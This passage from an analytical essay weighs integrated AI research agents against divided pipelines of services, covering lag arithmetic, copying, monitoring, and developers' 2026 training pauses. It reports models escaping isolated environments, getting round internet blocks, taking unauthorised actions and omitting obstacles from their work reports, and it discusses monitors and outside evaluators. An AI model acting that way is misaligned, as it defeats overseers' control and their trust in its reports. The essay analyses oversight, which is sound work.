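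Integrated agents would displace pipelines of bounded services only if the agents' speed advantage were large, lasting and unavailable to rivals, and if developers chose their research methods mainly for speed.

### How far behind a pipeline would fall

A laboratory whose loops take 17% longer, as in the invented example, needs seven months to do what its rival does in six, so it falls behind by one month in every seven. In general, if a loop takes a fraction *x* longer, the lag after *t* months is

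*t* × *x*/(1 + *x*).

| Extra time per loop | Where the figure comes from | Lag after a year | Time until the lag reaches four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Invented loop, very fast handoffs | 11 days | 11 years |
| 17% | Invented loop | 1.7 months | 28 months |
| 51% | Invented loop, misunderstandings found late | 4 months | 12 months |
| 80% | Rough estimate from the AIRA2 tests | 5.3 months | 9 months |

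This calculation assumes that the pace of research is constant and that slower loops slow progress in proportion. It overstates the lag if processors, not loop speed, limit progress.

Some developers already work about four months behind the leaders. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had trailed the best closed models by that much on average since January. Chinese developers such as Moonshot and Z.ai have kept releasing new models despite this lag. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with less than a tenth of the computation OpenAI used for GPT-5, though the GPT-5 figure is speculative. Kimi K2.5 came out within six months of GPT-5 and scored only about two points lower on Epoch's index.

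If a handicap of that size did not push Moonshot out, a 17% handicap in research time probably wouldn't either. But people can adapt and run open models themselves, which attracts users who might not accept a closed model four months behind.

### What copying does to a lead

Suppose a slower laboratory can always copy what the leader had four months ago. If both laboratories make the same discoveries in the same order, copying doesn't help until the slower one is four months behind. If its loops are 17% longer, it falls that far behind after 28 months, and then the lag stops growing.

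Copying helps much more if the laboratories make different discoveries. Suppose the laboratory with integrated agents makes seven discoveries a month, the one with pipelines makes six, and each learns of the other's discoveries after four months. The leader then has 28 recent discoveries that its rival lacks, and the rival has 24 that the leader lacks. Together they make 13 a month, so the leader's advantage of four discoveries stays at about nine days of combined progress. If the pipeline's loops took 50% longer than the integrated agents', the lead would still be only about 24 days, so copying cancels most of even a large speed advantage. Real laboratories are probably somewhere between the two cases, because they pursue many of the same ideas.

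The delay may be longer than four months. The eight-point gap that Epoch measured is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at three months in October 2025 but at six to seven months for cybersecurity skills a year later. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private tests may exaggerate the gap, because they often rely on outside hosting companies that may run the open models badly. In contrast, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found in June that the open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model only 3.4 months older, although the best closed model was well ahead of both. If the true delay is eight months, the nine-day lead becomes about 19 days.

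These estimates cover finished models. Research methods may spread more slowly, because a laboratory can use them for months without putting them in a product. Anthropic had METR's evidence redacted partly to keep such information from other developers.

Copying is also less useful in a fast takeoff. If a new generation takes three months, a rival with four-month-old methods is more than a generation behind.

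### Copying the structure

A laboratory that finds its pipeline too slow can also have the same model do the whole project in a different harness. Switching might take only weeks and would not require a new training run. Shimano's specialist rivals could not change so quickly.

If integrated agents were clearly faster and developers cared only about speed, laboratories could abandon pipelines within months. Easy copying would let slower laboratories switch before rivals overtook them. The change would take longer if the advantage depended on training one model for the whole job, as Du and colleagues did with MLExpert.

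If better handoffs between services shrank the speed advantage of integrated agents to 3%, a laboratory that had built its tests and monitoring around a pipeline would have little reason to switch.

### Reasons to accept a slower structure

One reason to keep research divided is that a service can check work it did not do. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad por el riesgo* (2026), OpenAI found that its two GPT-6.2 models omit obstacles from reports on their work more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Someone who read only the reports would miss those obstacles, but a separate checker could find them in the logs. An integrated agent could have the same checker, though. OpenAI also built Control Room, a central system that monitors its models' tasks and can stop them.

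A service with one narrow job is also easier to test. A laboratory can take a hundred old training runs it already understands, give them to an analysis service, and count the wrong explanations. It can't test the choice of a research direction this way, because nobody knows the right answer in advance. Giving that choice to a separate service doesn't make it easier to test.

Dividing the work can make it easier to trace blame. If test questions end up in the training data, the notes between services may show which one put them there, and such records could matter in court. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI, and that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". But some failures, such as mismatched test sets, cannot be traced to one service, because each may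 have followed its instructions exactly.

Limits on access are probably the best reason to split the work. In September, experimental OpenAI models got round a block on internet access. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company resumed training only after cutting its most capable models off from the internet. An agent in a closed environment can't look up a new paper, so another service has to fetch it. One extra half-hour handoff would lengthen the invented loop by about 3%, and no agent would have both internet access and control of the training code.

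Rules could also favour a divided structure. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, wants a law requiring companies to assess risks before each training run and before using a model internally. A laboratory that used a new model only for coding might find that assessment easier than one that gave the model whole projects. The proposal, as UA.News describes it, does not require any particular division of research among agents.

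Outside assessors do not need research to be split among services either. In November, OpenAI agreed to give Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire access to models, source code and monitoring systems. Apollo will examine, among other things, whether models have tried to subvert their developers during internal use. Messages between services would give Apollo more to read, but so would an integrated agent's log. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

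### Speed that developers gave up in 2026

Developers chose to slow down several times in 2026. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its isolated environment. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic then halted some reinforcement learning because agents in its test environments had taken unauthorised actions on the internet. Anthropic had earlier said it would not need to pause if it followed its safety guardrails, according to *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026).

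OpenAI paused training again in September and said it expected to "hit pause" in future too (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). The pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026), but Bloomberg wrote in mid-November that training had only recently resumed.

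OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it was not good enough at staying within its authorisation, and released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later. A delayed release probably reduces sales more than it slows research, since a company can keep using an unreleased model itself.

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had postponed pre-training its next model from November to January. Pre-training is the first and longest stage of building a model. In Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*, Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing had described a delay of more than a month, possibly the same one, to protect the model from theft. Smaller experiments continue, and Amodei expects them to recover some of the lost time.

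With a pipeline of that kind, whose loops are 17% longer, a laboratory would take almost ten months to fall six weeks behind. Anthropic accepted a six-week delay in one decision.

Anthropic also promised that for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to make future models more capable (Amodei, quoted in Reece 2026, *Today's AI safety posts*). This delay is almost exactly as long as the one handoffs caused in the earlier takeoff example, where pipelines added half a month to a three-month generation. It sets research back by less than 14 days, because the previous model can continue the research during the wait.

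OpenAI changed what its models could access, and Anthropic changed when it would train and use its own. Neither company was choosing divided research over integrated agents, but their decisions are evidence that developers will sometimes accept weeks of delay, usually after an incident. A pipeline slows every loop, even in months when nothing goes wrong, and a company may find that delay harder to justify.

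### The pressure to go faster

In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its commitment to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors. If developers chose research structures on the same basis, a laboratory might adopt a slower pipeline while ahead and switch back after losing its lead.

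Investors add to the pressure. Anthropic warned in its listing documents that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build its successors, but his company adopted a 14-day wait. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), OpenAI says its September pause came at "a real competitive cost" and complains that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. President Trump has said that the United States will not be "putting on brakes", because it wants to keep its lead over China.

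Amodei takes a middle position. In September, he called for embedded evaluators at every company, for governments and industry to govern the pace of AI together, and for coordination with China. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he calls a full stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He also argues that developers compete on responsible practices as well as speed. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then take more interest in that practice. If he is right, a laboratory could attract good staff by adopting a structure that outsiders can inspect, though this is a chief executive's account of his own company.

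Limits that applied to all developers would reduce the disadvantage of the slower structure. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, propose that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Suppose a laboratory using integrated agents reaches a threshold in 12 months and then needs three months to show that its safeguards work. A laboratory using pipelines would reach it in 14 months. If its divided system were easier to inspect and needed only one month, both laboratories would pass the threshold after 15 months.

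Such limits would have to bind every laboratory, and Ngo warns against relying on global coordination, which he thinks people are generally bad at. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that OpenAI's proposal does not specify where the first limit would be set, who would verify compliance, or what would happen to a laboratory that did not comply.
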